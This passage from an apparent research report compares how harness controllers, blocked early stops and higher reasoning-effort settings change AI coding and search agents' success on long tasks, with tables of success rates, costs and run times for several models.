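The tracking result needs some caution because the controller contributed directly to the agent's success. Cai and colleagues tested its components separately with GPT-4.1. Filtering duplicates alone was no better than blocking early stops, while remembering search pages raised success to 44%. Combining the two added nothing. The rise to 72% came from a feature that could turn documents the agent had already seen into new submissions. This may also explain why three models of different ability scored almost the same with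 the controller.

A second set of tasks required small data checks and corrections. When the harness blocked early stops, all three models used their whole budget in every run and completed no tasks. With a controller that tracked unfinished items, they completed 25% to 50% of the tasks.

Cai and colleagues also tested two commercial coding agents, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, on the larger searches. Each succeeded on seven of nine tasks that required 50 items, but on only three of nine that required 100. The prompt already told them to continue until they reached the target, and adding a detailed checklist didn't change the number of successes. Even an agent that was equally reliable throughout would succeed less often on the longer tasks. If it completed 50 items 78% of the time, it would complete two such batches in a row about 60% of the time, or on roughly five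 tasks out of nine. With so few tasks, chance could account for some of the remaining difference.

### Raising reasoning effort

A developer can also change the effort setting without changing the prompt or harness. *Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, 2026) compared default and maximum effort on 20 requests for new features in Fizzy, a web application. Each model attempted every request three times at each setting, for 60 runs per setting. The costs below are for all 60 runs, and the times are per run.

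| Model | Success | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35% → 53% | $150 → $398 | 9 → 24 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32% → 32% | $548 → $1,146 | 23 → 45 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25% → 32% | $591 → $902 | 24 → 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% → 28% | $45 → $221 | 11 → 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% → 27% | $1.69 → $29 | 3 → 19 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% → 23% | $175 → $191 | 27 → 25 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 10% → 20% | $158 → $782 | 12 → 20 |
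| Grok 4.6 | 15% → 17% | $254 → $395 | 17 → 24 |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 12% → 17% | $23 → $33 | 27 → 39 |

GPT-5.6 Luna's behaviour changed the most. At default effort it took 19 steps per run and solved nothing. At maximum effort it took 90 steps per run, ran the tests five times as often and succeeded in 16 of 60 runs, at about $1.80 per success. It was more persistent in the ordinary sense, but it probably also made better decisions, because maximum effort gave OpenAI's models three to eight times as many reasoning tokens per step.

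Claude Fable 5.1 worked for twice as long but didn't succeed in any more runs, and each success cost about $60. It generally failed the same checks on the same requests as before, so it seems to have needed something other than more time.

The results differ between developers partly because their settings change the amount of reasoning by different amounts. Reasoning per step rose by about 60% for Claude Opus, 25% for Grok and only 3% for Gemini, so Gemini's result provides little evidence of how more reasoning would affect it. The smaller changes in success, one more successful run for Grok and three fewer for Gemini, could also be due to chance. The runs were repeated attempts at only 20 requests, which give less information than 60 separate tasks would.

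### How large the effects are

The table compares these changes, in percentage points, with the gap between the best and worst models before each change. It includes only the models tested both ways. For PushBench, it covers the search tasks in both frameworks.

| Change | Effect on the same model | Gap between models |
|---|---|---|
| Full-budget training, with all turns available | +9 to +11 | 6 |
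| No early exit and new prompts, PaperBench | −5 to +11 | 18 |
| Early stops blocked, PushBench | −6 to +17 | 28 |
| Progress tracked, PushBench | +39 to +69 | 28 |
| Highest effort, *Agents on Rails* | −5 to +27 | 35 |

Training and software can therefore matter as much as the choice of model, and sometimes more. They can also change which model does better. GPT-5.6 Luna did far worse than the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol when both ran at their default effort, but Luna at maximum effort did better than Sol at its default.

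But most of these changes affected more than the willingness to continue. Training improved recovery from mistakes, higher effort gave models more time to think, and the tracking controller found new work for the agents. PushBench came closest to testing persistence alone when it blocked early stops and changed nothing else. On average, that raised success on the search tasks by about 6 points, roughly a fifth of the gap between the models.
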